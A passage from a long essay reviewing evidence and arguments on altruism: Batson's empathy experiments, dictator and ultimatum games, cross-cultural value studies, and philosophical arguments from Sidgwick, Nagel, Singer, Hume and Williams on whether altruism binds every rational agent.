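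The experimenters told some observers that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds, and told the others that they could leave at once. To vary empathy, they showed each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very similar to the observer's own or very different.

If observers wanted only to end their own distress, an easy exit should have reduced helping in both empathy groups. If empathy made them want Elaine to suffer less, an easy exit should have made little difference in the high-empathy group, because Elaine would still be receiving shocks after they left. The predictions of the two theories therefore differ only for people with high empathy who could leave easily.

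| Observer's situation | Predicted helping if the aim is to end one's own distress | Predicted helping if empathy produces altruism | Agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy to leave | Low | Low | 18% |
| Low empathy, hard to leave | High | High | 64% |
| High empathy, easy to leave | Low | High | 91% |
| High empathy, hard to leave | High | High | 82% |

Each group had only eleven women, so the percentages represent 2, 7, 10 and 9 people. The gap between 91 and 82 per cent is one person, which is too small to mean anything. The gap between 10 and 2 among those who could leave easily is much harder to attribute to chance, and Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments with a different need and a different way of making escape easy.

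In one version, the researchers told participants that the shocks were at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people with high empathy then tended to leave when they could. The researchers had expected this, reasonably, because someone can sincerely want to spare Elaine pain and want even more to avoid severe pain herself. But the result is no evidence for altruism, since a defender of egoism would have expected it too.

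A more serious objection is that walking out of the room may not end the distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of leaving your mother in grave trouble, when you probably wouldn't expect to stop thinking about her. If participants with high empathy expected to keep thinking about Elaine, helping was their only way to feel better, and both theories predict that they would help. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. Participants who felt more empathy helped more even when they thought it would be easy, so dread of the memory is unlikely to explain the earlier results.

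### Blame, guilt and sadness

Another possibility is that people help because they fear what others will think of them. Batson's group gave participants two notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student far from home, and later an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some participants believed the experimenter and Janet would both know if they refused. For others, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous forms, and promised Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the rest, whether or not anyone would find out.

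People can feel guilty about refusing to help even when nobody else knows, so the researchers tested whether guilt motivates helping by giving some participants an excuse to refuse. They told some participants that five of the seven people asked before them had agreed to help a young woman, and told others that only two had. Hearing that most people had refused made refusing easier to justify, and it reduced helping among participants with low empathy but not among those with high empathy.

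One of these experiments used a qualifying test. Participants could volunteer to take someone else's shocks, but only if they passed. When the experimenters said that most people fail the test, anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame. People with low empathy did worse when the standard was hard than when it was easy, while people with high empathy did better, as if they were trying to qualify.

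The researchers also tested whether people helped in order to feel proud of themselves. They led participants to expect an opportunity to save someone from shocks, then took it away from half of them, apparently by chance. In some cases the threat of shocks also disappeared by chance. If participants wanted the credit, they should have felt worse when they lost the opportunity to earn it. Instead, those with high empathy were in a better mood whenever the other person was safe, regardless of how that came about.

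An egoist can reply that people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. Batson's group tried to test this by letting participants choose between a second interview with a person in need and an interview with somebody else. They told participants that experts put the chance of the person being much better by then at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Participants who wanted to share the person's joy should have been keener to hear the second interview when the odds were better. Those with high empathy were more likely overall to choose the person in need, but their interest did not rise with the odds. This is some evidence against the egoist's explanation, though the experiment measured whether participants wanted to hear how the person was doing, not whether they would help her.

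The social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up soon should have less reason to help. Cialdini and Mark Schaller tested this in an experiment and claimed support for the proposal, but admitted that their evidence was weak. Batson's group ran two similar experiments in which people with high empathy still helped. Batson and Shaw judged that the mood explanation was probably wrong but added, "of course we may be the ones who are wrong".

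### Cialdini's merging of self and other

Cialdini later raised a different objection with Brown and colleagues. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), they argued that when we feel close to someone, we see part of ourselves in that person. If the line between self and other is unclear, it is also unclear whether helping that person is selfish or selfless.

In the first of their three studies, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative and imagined that this person had just lost their apartment. The students then chose from a list of increasingly demanding kinds of help, such as handing over an apartment guide, driving the person around for a few hours or offering a place to stay. The researchers measured "oneness" by asking the students which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best represented the relationship,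 and how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. Across the three studies, empathy no longer predicted helping once the analysis accounted for oneness.

This probably doesn't make the help selfish. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is not being altruistic, because she is the one who will spend the money. Helping a friend would be selfish in this way only if the helper thought that she and the friend were literally one person, and choosing a pair of overlapping circles doesn't show that. Cialdini and colleagues explicitly say that they mean a conceptual merging, not a confusion of physical identities. If so, a student who offers her sister a sofa to sleep on still knows that her sister is the one who has lost her home, and wants her sister to be housed.

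Cialdini and colleagues also appeal to Hamilton's theory. They say that because relatives share genes, the "self" in self-interest can be located in another person. But this again mistakes an ultimate explanation for a motive.

The statistical finding would still be a problem for Batson if closeness, not empathy, caused the helping. Batson's group replied the same year with two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as flaws in Cialdini's method, and in these empathy did increase helping. Small samples remained a worry in this research until 2018, when William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping in a preregistered online study of 680 people. Their result strengthens the case that empathy leads to helping, but it can't by itself show what the helpers ultimately want.

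Cialdini and colleagues make a better point about the research as a whole. Batson's group ruled out guilt in one situation, sadness in another and shared joy in a third. An egoist could hold that people helped out of sadness in the experiment about guilt, and out of guilt in the experiment about sadness. This is possible, but egoism began as the simpler theory, and it now needs a new selfish motive for each experiment, always one that the experiment happened not to test.

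### Motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic

Disproving egoism would not prove altruism, because both could be false. Someone who wants revenge, whatever harm it does her, is seeking neither her own benefit nor anyone else's. Similarly, a helper's ultimate aim might be to uphold a principle such as justice, and the benefit to the other person would then be incidental. Batson concedes that there is no clear evidence either way on whether people ever hold principles as ultimate aims.

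The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds other explanations that the experiments leave open. People may simply want to follow their society's rules of behavior, most of which nobody would call moral principles. Some helping may also be habit, which persists because it once brought rewards and no longer serves any aim. And some participants may have believed that God was watching, even when a sealed envelope hid their choice from other people. This would explain Batson's results only if they also believed that God punishes a refusal more severely when one feels empathy. That belief seems strange, but no one has systematically tested whether it plays a part.

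According to the encyclopedia, Batson has made a strong case against many egoist theories but has not proved that altruism exists. It adds that he has arguably achieved more in four decades than philosophers relying on argument and anecdote did in the previous two thousand years. Mendonca Junior (2023) is more pessimistic. In *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, he argues that defining altruism by ultimate desires makes the debate virtually impossible to settle, and proposes treating altruism as a virtue instead.

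He is right that no experiment can exclude every motive that someone might think of later. But this is true of most claims about what people want, and in ordinary life we still think Frank can learn something about Suzie. The experiments make it more likely than not that some people, some of the time, want another person's suffering to end for that person's sake. They also weaken egoism's main attraction, its simplicity. Batson and Shaw argue that once we need altruism to explain even a few cases, simplicity is no longer a reason to prefer a selfish explanation wherever one is available.

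### Infants and chimpanzees

Children help others from a very young age, which suggests that concern for others isn't only a lesson parents teach with rewards and punishments. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months with an adult who ran into small difficulties. For example, he dropped a clothespin and couldn't reach it, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full. In a matching situation, he threw the clothespin down on purpose. The children helped more often when he seemed to need it, so they weren't just fetching things for fun. Nearly all of them helped at least once, without praise or reward.

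In similar tests, three young chimpanzees raised by people handed over objects that the adult was reaching for, but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. An outstretched arm makes it obvious what someone wants, so the chimpanzees may have been willing to help in the other cases without understanding what was needed.

Later studies by Warneken and his collaborators found that toddlers will leave a new toy or climb over obstacles to help, even when their parents are out of the room. There is also some evidence that rewarding 20-month-olds for helping makes them less inclined to help afterwards, which is hard to explain if they help for the reward.

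These findings are good evidence about the origins of helping. It appears early and with little obvious teaching, and a limited form of it in chimpanzees suggests that the tendency is older than our species. The findings are much weaker evidence about motives, because nobody has given toddlers the kind of tests Batson gave students. Parents may have rewarded the children for helping before. The children may also want approval, although they seem to start managing their reputations carefully only later. May notes that an egoist could even say we are born believing that concern for others will benefit us.

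Batson (2009) thinks much of the helping by children and other primates probably doesn't come from empathy. If so, either it isn't altruistic or altruistic motives have another source that his experiments didn't study.

If parents' rewards did produce a child's wish to help, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would call the result "non-classical" altruism, because the child came to want another's good through a process that served her own. That classification seems sensible, because how she acquired the desire is a separate question from what she desires. Similarly, a person who learned to love music through her parents' bribes may now love it for itself.

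### The dictator game

Economists usually use money to study generosity. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has to accept the decision. The players are normally anonymous strangers who never play together again. The recipient can't punish a stingy player or repay a generous one, so a player who cares only about their own money should give nothing.

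Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that players gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. More than a third gave nothing, and about one in six split the money equally.

Giving in dictator games looks like preference altruism, since the players' choices seem to put weight on what others receive, but far fewer players give when the rules also let them take money. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave both players $5 and let one of them share out a further $5. About seven in ten gave some of it away. When the rules also let that player take $1 from the other, only about a third gave anything, and when the player could take as much as $5, one in ten did. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar fall in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008).

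If players gave because they wanted a stranger to have the money, the option to take should not have mattered so much. They could still give, and they had no new reason to keep the money. Many players probably respond to what seems to be expected of them. When they can only give or not give, keeping everything is the meanest choice. Once they can also take, they can keep everything and still feel fairly decent. The experimenter can usually see the choice too, even when the other player can't identify who made it, and the money is a windfall that nobody has worked for.

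List's result shows that how much a person gives in one version of the game is a poor measure of how much they care about others. It doesn't show that the players were indifferent to each other. A player who could take $5 from a stranger and declines has also given up money, though an experimenter who counts only gifts will record her as giving nothing.

Brain scans don't remove the difficulty of identifying a person's motive for giving. Orui, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, reviewed 45 studies of the brain and body during altruistic tasks, most of which asked people to give up money. They tried to separate tasks that reflect concern for others from those in which strategy might explain the choice, and they put several versions of the dictator game in the first group. A scan can show what happens in the brain while a player gives. But if giving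 in such a game is the only evidence that the player's motive was altruistic, any doubt about what the game measures also applies to the scan.

### What behaviour can reveal about motive

A single generous act could come from almost any motive. We learn more by seeing whether a person keeps helping when she could get the personal benefit we suspect she wants without helping. The volunteers who worked harder on a test they could have failed without blame are therefore better evidence of concern for others than a one-time gift of money, however large.

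This method depends on knowing which other motives might explain the helping. Batson's group could test for guilt, pride, sadness and the wish to look away because everyone in the debate had felt these things and knew roughly what would relieve them. Participants could also report feeling tender or upset, and the experimenters had reason to take these reports seriously because the participants had bodies, upbringings and emotions much like their own. Such reports are fallible about motives, but they narrow the possibilities. An experimenter who gives the dictator game to a language model can measure how much it gives and vary the rules, as List did, but has no comparable experience from which to work out what other motives the model might have, or whether it has any.

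## Cross-cultural comparison: whether all societies value helping others

Much of the evidence about human motives comes from studies of university students, who may not be typical of people in general. To learn whether altruism occurs in every society, researchers have to study many societies, including small and remote ones. They also have to ask whom people think they should help.

Philosophers argued about this long before there was much systematic evidence. John Locke wrote in 1690 that nearly every moral principle was slighted or condemned by some society. David Hume thought that people of all nations and ages esteemed qualities such as friendship, sympathy and fidelity.

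### The records of sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the two views against written records. Its theory is that morals are solutions to the recurring problems of living together, and that both natural selection and culture have produced such solutions. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting others' property.

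The records came from a large archive of ethnographies, accounts by observers who have lived among the people they describe. The sample covered 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. A search for passages about ethics, norms and related subjects produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

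Coders then decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A behaviour counted as good if the paragraph described it as right, virtuous or a duty, or described people condemning those who failed to do it. Two authors read everything. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

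Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception was about the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respecting property as good.

| Behaviour | Societies whose records present it as good |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 47 (78%) |
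| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed goods | 9 (15%) |

The lower percentages don't mean that the other societies were indifferent. Most of the ethnographers were not trying to list moral values, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven behaviours in societies with more relevant paragraphs in the archive. The coders also found no society that condemned any of the seven overall. Still, the records show approval of helping kin in 47 societies and contain nothing about it for the other 13, so it is very likely, but not certain, that helping kin is a universal value in occurrence. Curry and colleagues call the seven behaviours "plausible candidates for universal moral rules" and concede that some society outside their sample might be a counterexample.

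The coding was less objective than the near-perfect score suggests. The authors' initial agreement with the third coder was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained evidence of a behaviour, never about whether the evidence was positive or negative. Different coders might therefore have produced a different total, but probably not many more negative judgements.

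### What the study left out

The study did not count altruism as such. The ethnographies contain plenty of praise for sharing and generosity, and contempt for stinginess. However, the ethnographers often did not make clear whether people were sharing with relatives, friends, members of their group or people in general, so the authors often could not classify these passages. Agreement between coders was lowest, at 0.14, on dividing disputed goods, because the third coder had included general sharing and the authors had not. The missing information about recipients matters because the scope of altruism depends on who receives the help.

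Under their instructions, the coders also counted some behaviour that is good for insiders and bad for everyone else. Examples of helping kin included favouring one's family and avenging a relative's death, and examples of helping one's group included going to war to defend it. A paragraph that praised a man for killing his brother's murderer could therefore count as evidence that a society values helping kin.

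The paper does not claim to have found that altruism is universal. Its reply to critics describes morals as strategies for cooperation "(as opposed to altruism)" and predicts that these strategies will serve the genes of the people who follow them. That is a claim about why the strategies evolved, and it leaves open what motivates someone who sits up all night with a sick brother. The ethnographies don't settle this either, because they report what people praise, and people can praise an act without knowing or caring why somebody did it.

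The researchers also could not measure how strongly each society held a value, or which value took priority when two conflicted. They had the impression that societies differed in whether family or group came first. In a comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued loyalty to parents, so a coder who recorded only whether that value was present would have missed their disagreement.

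### Care for one's own circle and care for everyone

Researchers can measure the scope of concern more directly with surveys, by asking people separately about those close to them and about everyone else. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire that lists more than fifty values, such as "helpful", "equality" and "wealth". Respondents rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz groups most of the values into ten types, two of which concern the good of others.

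"Benevolence" is concern for the welfare of people one has frequent personal contact with. Its items are being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. "Universalism" is understanding, tolerance and protection for the welfare of all people and of nature. Its items include equality, social justice, a world at peace and protecting the environment.

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares value ratings from three groups: representative samples of adults from 13 nations or regions within them, schoolteachers in 56 nations, and college students in 54. People in some countries rate everything higher, so Schwartz and Bardi adjusted each sample's ratings to average about 4.

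| Type of value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 (1st of 10) | 4.68 (1st) | 4.59 (1st) |
| Universalism | 4.42 (tied for 2nd) | 4.41 (3rd) | 4.25 (3rd) |
| Power | 2.35 (10th) | 2.38 (10th) | 2.39 (10th) |

Nations largely agreed in these ratings. A typical nation's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the other nations. People in most places therefore claim to value the good of others highly and to value status and control over others least. They also put their own circle first, but only by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale.

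Schwartz and Bardi think that benevolence ranks first because children learn values in families, which could not function without helpfulness and loyalty. Universalism becomes important when people must deal with outsiders, as in schools and workplaces. It can even threaten a group during a conflict, since a soldier who cares equally about the enemy's welfare is less useful to his own side. This explanation fits the favouritism that evolutionary theory predicts, although it is based on what societies need rather than on genes.

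The ratings are an imperfect measure of altruism. A person can score well on benevolence by valuing honesty and responsibility, and on universalism by valuing wisdom and "a world of beauty". People can also claim to value equality without acting on it. Schwartz and Bardi reply that answers to the questionnaire are related to real behaviour, including voting, cooperation and care for the environment, and that in Finland and Israel people who like to make a good impression did not give systematically higher ratings. These findings are a reason to take the answers seriously, but they don't show how much a respondent would give up for a stranger.

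Respondents in the black African samples, and students in Fiji and the Philippines, were exceptions to the general pattern and rated conformity highest. The researchers suggest that conformity matters more in large households where many relatives depend on one another. However, respondents in some of these samples had trouble with the abstract questions, which made their answers less reliable.

American students surveyed between 1989 and 1995 rated benevolence slightly above the average for students around the world (4.70 against 4.59) but universalism far below it (3.77 against 4.25), ranking it seventh among their values. Teachers in Singapore rated benevolence almost exactly at the average for teachers and universalism somewhat below it. People can therefore care about their own circle as much as others do while caring less about outsiders.

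Concern for anything beyond humans is harder to measure with this questionnaire. Universalism includes nature, but no item covers animal suffering or machines. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the norm in India against killing or eating cows, which they blame for overgrazing and hunger, as a moral rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues answer that people may protect cows because they see them as family, as in the Hindi saying that the cow is our mother, or because they are grateful for what cows provide. If they see cows as family, the rule extends concern beyond humans without expressing concern for animals in general.

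### Games in small-scale societies

What people value can differ from what they do when they have to give something up. Economists had found that students across the world played games with money in broadly similar ways, perhaps because students have much in common. Henrich (2000) compared the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon with a group in Los Angeles, questioning the assumption that people everywhere would respond alike. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports a much larger project, with experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries.

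The researchers used the dictator game and two others. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to split a sum, and if the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. If both players care only about money, the second should accept any offer above zero, and the first, expecting this, should offer as little as possible. But students usually offer half, and they reject offers of a fifth of the sum about half the time.

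A large offer in the ultimatum game is weak evidence of altruism, because a selfish player may make one to avoid rejection. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and the second will certainly accept $5 but has only a 50% chance of accepting $2. Offering $5 leaves the first player with $5, while offering $2 leaves $8 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $4 on average. A selfish player would therefore do better to offer $5. Students' offers are indeed lower in the dictator game, where the second player cannot reject an offer.

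In the public goods game, each player can put money into a common fund. The experimenters increase the fund by half, or sometimes double it, and divide it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. If there are four players and the fund grows by half, a dollar becomes $1.50, and each player gets 37.5 cents. Whoever gave the dollar is 62.5 cents worse off, and the other three gain $1.125 between them. A player who cares only about her own money should therefore give nothing, though everyone would end up with more if they all gave than if nobody did.

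Henrich and colleagues studied 15 societies and found none in which people behaved as pure self-interest predicts. This supports the idea that some regard for others, or for fair dealing, occurs everywhere. The finding doesn't show that people in all 15 societies were generous, because rejecting a low offer also conflicts with self-interest, and doing so leaves both players with nothing.

Behaviour also varied much more between these societies than it had between groups of students. People tended to be more generous and cooperative in societies that relied more on markets and in those where working together brought greater rewards in everyday life. Individual differences such as wealth and age did not consistently explain how people played. In many of the societies, people's play resembled their ordinary dealings with one another.

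Differences between societies in how much people give in the dictator game are hard to interpret. John List's version of the game, in which players could also take money, suggests that giving depends on what players think others expect of them. People in different societies may bring different expectations to an unfamiliar game, so smaller gifts in one society need not mean that its members care less about each other. Someone who sees no reason to give cash to an anonymous stranger may still consider it an obvious duty to share food with a hungry neighbour.

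Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) argue in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* that kinship and reciprocity do not easily explain fair dealing in large groups of unrelated people. Such groups may have needed norms and institutions to sustain it. If so, people who take part in markets and world religions should treat strangers more fairly. The earlier finding about markets fits this prediction, but a correlation between societies cannot show whether markets make people fairer or fair people find it easier to trade. If the argument is right, people in different societies may have inherited much the same tendency to help and still treat strangers very differently.

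### Agreement and validity

Every society very probably values some kinds of helping. This agreement does not show that the value is universally valid, in the sense that any rational agent has a reason to help, because natural selection would produce the same agreement and culture could too. All humans share an evolutionary history in which selection favoured helping relatives and returning favours, so we should expect people everywhere to approve of both. Every society also has children to raise and quarrels to settle, and a society that despised all help would not last long. We would also expect widespread agreement if everyone could see by reasoning that helping is right.

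All three explanations predict this evidence equally well, so we cannot use it to decide which is true. If sixty thermometers from the same factory all read 20 degrees, we can infer the temperature from their agreement only if we have some other reason to trust the factory. Anthropologists cannot make an independent check because they have only one species to study, and the check would require agents that can reason but do not share our ancestry.

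Revenge shows why it is risky to infer that a value is binding because it is common. In one set of cross-cultural data that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 of 80 cultures prescribe revenge. If wide approval of helping were enough to give every rational agent a reason to help, wide approval of revenge or of deference to chiefs would seem to give them a reason for those too. Wong makes a related point about cooperation, that behaviour can become common through contingent circumstances that do not justify it.

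Even if agreement were good evidence of validity, it would favour partiality over impartial altruism, because the best-supported common values are duties to particular people, such as one's relatives and one's group. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator on the study, mentions utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight. (Utilitarians hold that we should do whatever most increases welfare, counting everyone's equally.) Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for societies with such views and found none. They call these beliefs "outliers" and suggest that they may be new morals that will fail because they do not support stable cooperation.

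They may be right about how many people will ever live by such a view, but a sound argument for impartial concern would hold even if no society accepted it.

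## Philosophical argument: whether altruism binds any rational agent

Some philosophers have tried to show that every rational agent has a reason to help others, whatever it wants and however it came to exist. If any of them succeeded, altruism would be universally valid, and the reason would apply to an intelligent machine or an alien as much as to a human. Three well-known attempts come from Henry Sidgwick, Thomas Nagel and Peter Singer.

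### Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence

Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that a few moral principles are self-evident, meaning that anyone who properly understands them can see that they are true, as with the axioms of geometry. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he derived a duty of benevolence from two of them:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's.
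2. A rational being should aim at good in general, and not only at some part of it.

It follows that I should care about another person's good as much as my own, unless it is a smaller good, or I am less sure what it is or how to bring it about. Suppose I have one painkiller and a headache that will last another hour, while a stranger has an equally bad headache that will last three. If the pill would work equally well for either of us, I should give it to the stranger.

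An egoist can escape this argument by declining to take the universe's point of view. (Egoism here is a view about what we have reason to do, whereas psychological egoism is a view about what motivates us.) If he claims that his happiness is important from the universe's point of view, he has to explain why it is more important than anyone else's. But Sidgwick's first principle doesn't contradict him if he claims only that *he* has a reason to pursue it.

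Sidgwick found it just as rational to aim at one's own good as to aim at everyone's, and concluded that reason cannot settle what we should do when the two conflict (Hauskeller, 2015, *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*). He called this problem the "dualism of practical reason". In the headache example, I would have to keep the pill to serve my own good and give it away to serve everyone's. So Sidgwick did not believe he had shown that a purely self-interested agent is irrational.

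### Nagel's comparison with prudence

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to show that egoists are mistaken by their own standards. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he uses "altruism" to mean a willingness to act in other people's interests without an ulterior motive. This is close to what we have called psychological altruism, and it requires no great sacrifice.

Nagel begins with prudence. Suppose I will have a terrible toothache next month unless I see a dentist today. I may feel no desire today to avoid such a distant pain, but I still seem to have a reason to go. He argues that I have this reason because next month is as real as today and I will exist at both times. If I admitted that I will have a reason next month to want the pain gone, but denied that this gives me any reason to act now, I would be treating my future as if it were not really mine.

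Altruism, he argues, rests in the same way on recognising that other people are as real as oneself. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. I have a reason to stop my own pain.
2. I am one person among others who are equally real, so I can also think about my situation from the outside, as the situation of someone who happens to be me.
3. Whatever I judge about my reasons from the inside, I must be able to judge from the outside too, and with the same power to move me.
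4. From the outside, the reason to stop the pain is that someone is suffering, and it makes no difference which person it is.
5. So anyone's pain gives me a reason to stop it.

Nagel supports this with an example about resentment. If a stranger is standing on your gouty toes, you dislike it, but you also think he has a reason to move. That reason must be that they are somebody's toes, since the fact that they are yours means nothing special to him. You would then have the same reason to move if you were standing on his.

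Egoists can object to the third and fourth steps. The principle "Everyone has a reason to stop their own pain" applies to all people alike, and an egoist can look at himself from the outside and agree that this man has a reason to see a dentist. He doesn't have to add that anyone else has a reason to take the man there. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen without having any reason to help. Nagel would answer that the egoist's judgement no longer motivates him when he makes it from the outside, but the egoist can ask why it should. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel conceded that some reasons apply only to the person whose projects or attachments are at stake, though he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

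There is also an obvious difference between my future self and a stranger. If I put up with the dentist's drill, I avoid a toothache later, but if I put up with pain for a stranger, the stranger benefits and I don't. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this difference matters less than it seems to. If I am the same person over time only because my experiences form a connected chain, then the boundary between my life and other lives is less deep than it appears.

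Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that an egoist can accept Parfit's view and still try to make his own chain of experiences as good as possible. Egoism is harder to defend if, as one Buddhist view holds, there are moments of consciousness but no lasting self that has them. Crisp now finds this view more plausible than he once did. If it is true, more well-being could still make the world better, but it is hard to see what would be good "for me".

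Nagel's comparison challenges egoism but doesn't refute it. Egoists usually claim that I have a reason to care about my own pain whenever it occurs, but no reason to care about anyone else's. They therefore need to explain why the difference between two people matters so much more than the difference between two times.

### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer accepts the biological account that our ancestors' concern for others began with relatives and with partners who returned favours. But he argues that once they lived in groups and could speak, they had to defend their behaviour to each other. "Because it's good for me" persuades nobody else, so they needed reasons that others could accept. If I claim a larger share of the meat because I am the best hunter, I have to accept the same claim from you when you hunt better.

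People who argue this way can also ask why the argument should apply only within the group. An outsider's hunger seems no different from an insider's, so preferring insiders starts to look as arbitrary as preferring oneself. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take someone further than she meant to go.

But consistency is a reason to extend a concern only if the concern was justified to begin with. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, repeats an example from the philosopher Guy Kahane, in which a man feels compelled to count the blades of grass behind his house. His lawn is no different from any other, so consistency would seem to require him to count all the grass on earth, but he would do better to stop counting. Likewise, someone who learns that his preference for his own group is arbitrary could become consistent by caring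 about nobody.

Singer may well be right about how people who already cared about some others came to care about many more. But his argument gives an agent that has never cared about anyone no reason to start caring.

### Whether reasons depend on desires

David Hume would have rejected all three arguments because he thought we can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but not what to want in the first place. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, a person has a reason to help a stranger only if helping serves something she cares about. Most people care about others to some degree, so most people have such reasons. A man who cared about nobody would have none, and we could call him callous and imprison him, but we could not call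 him irrational.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more careful version in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound thinking from motives he already has could lead him to conclude that he should do it. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If clear, well-informed thinking from his present motives would never lead him to enlist, then on Williams's view he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family tell him. If Williams is right, altruism can bind every rational agent only if sound thinking would lead to it from every possible set of motives.

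Nagel answers that recognising a reason can produce a desire. When I realise that I must see the dentist to avoid a toothache next month, I may come to want to go because I have seen that I have a reason to. So even if people never act without some desire, it doesn't follow that their reasons come from their desires. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek draw on Parfit and Sidgwick to defend an alternative to Hume's view, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

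Parfit's best-known example against Hume is a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has made no mistake about the facts, including how much the agony will hurt, and his preferences do not conflict. A follower of Hume therefore has to say that he is strange but not irrational, which is hard to believe. The example counts against the claim that all reasons depend on desires. However, it concerns only how a man treats his own pain, and someone could agree that ignoring one's own agony on Tuesday is irrational while denying that ignoring a stranger's is.

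### Whether everyone counts equally

Other critics agree that we have reasons to help strangers but deny that these are as strong as our reasons to help the people closest to us. The Chinese philosopher Mozi, who lived in the fifth century BCE, taught "inclusive care", by which people would care about other families and states as they do about their own. He asked his opponents to imagine a man leaving for a dangerous war who must entrust his family to a friend. Mozi argued that even people who scoff at inclusive care would choose a friend who cares for other people's parents as he does for his own over one who doesn't. They would, but because they want their own families to be safe. The example shows that partial people benefit from having impartial friends, but not that they have a reason to be impartial themselves.

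Mencius, a fourth-century BCE Confucian, called Mozi a beast for this doctrine, though Cofnas notes that Mencius may have misread it as denying that we owe our fathers anything special. Mencius thought anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they hoped to win the parents' favour. But he held that care begins in the family and should be weaker towards people further away.

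Williams objected to impartiality too. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man needs to work out that morality permits husbands to save their wives, he has had "one thought too many". His wife could reasonably hope that the thought of her would be enough to move him. Williams also argued that such attachments give people a reason to go on living at all, so it would be unreasonable to demand that people set them aside whenever impartial morality required it.

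Utilitarians usually reply that an impartial morality can recommend partial feelings, because children do better when parents love their own children more than other people's. This reply justifies much of ordinary family life, but Williams thinks it is the wrong sort of justification for the husband, who does not love his wife in order to increase the general happiness.

These objections count against equal concern for everyone, but they don't show that a stranger's pain gives us no reason to act. Crisp defends a weaker principle, that we always have some reason to do what would produce the most happiness. In reply to critics who worry that this could lead to injustice, he describes a choice between two actions that involve exactly the same injustice, one of which makes people happier. If the actions don't differ in any other way, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a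 reason to prefer the happier outcome.

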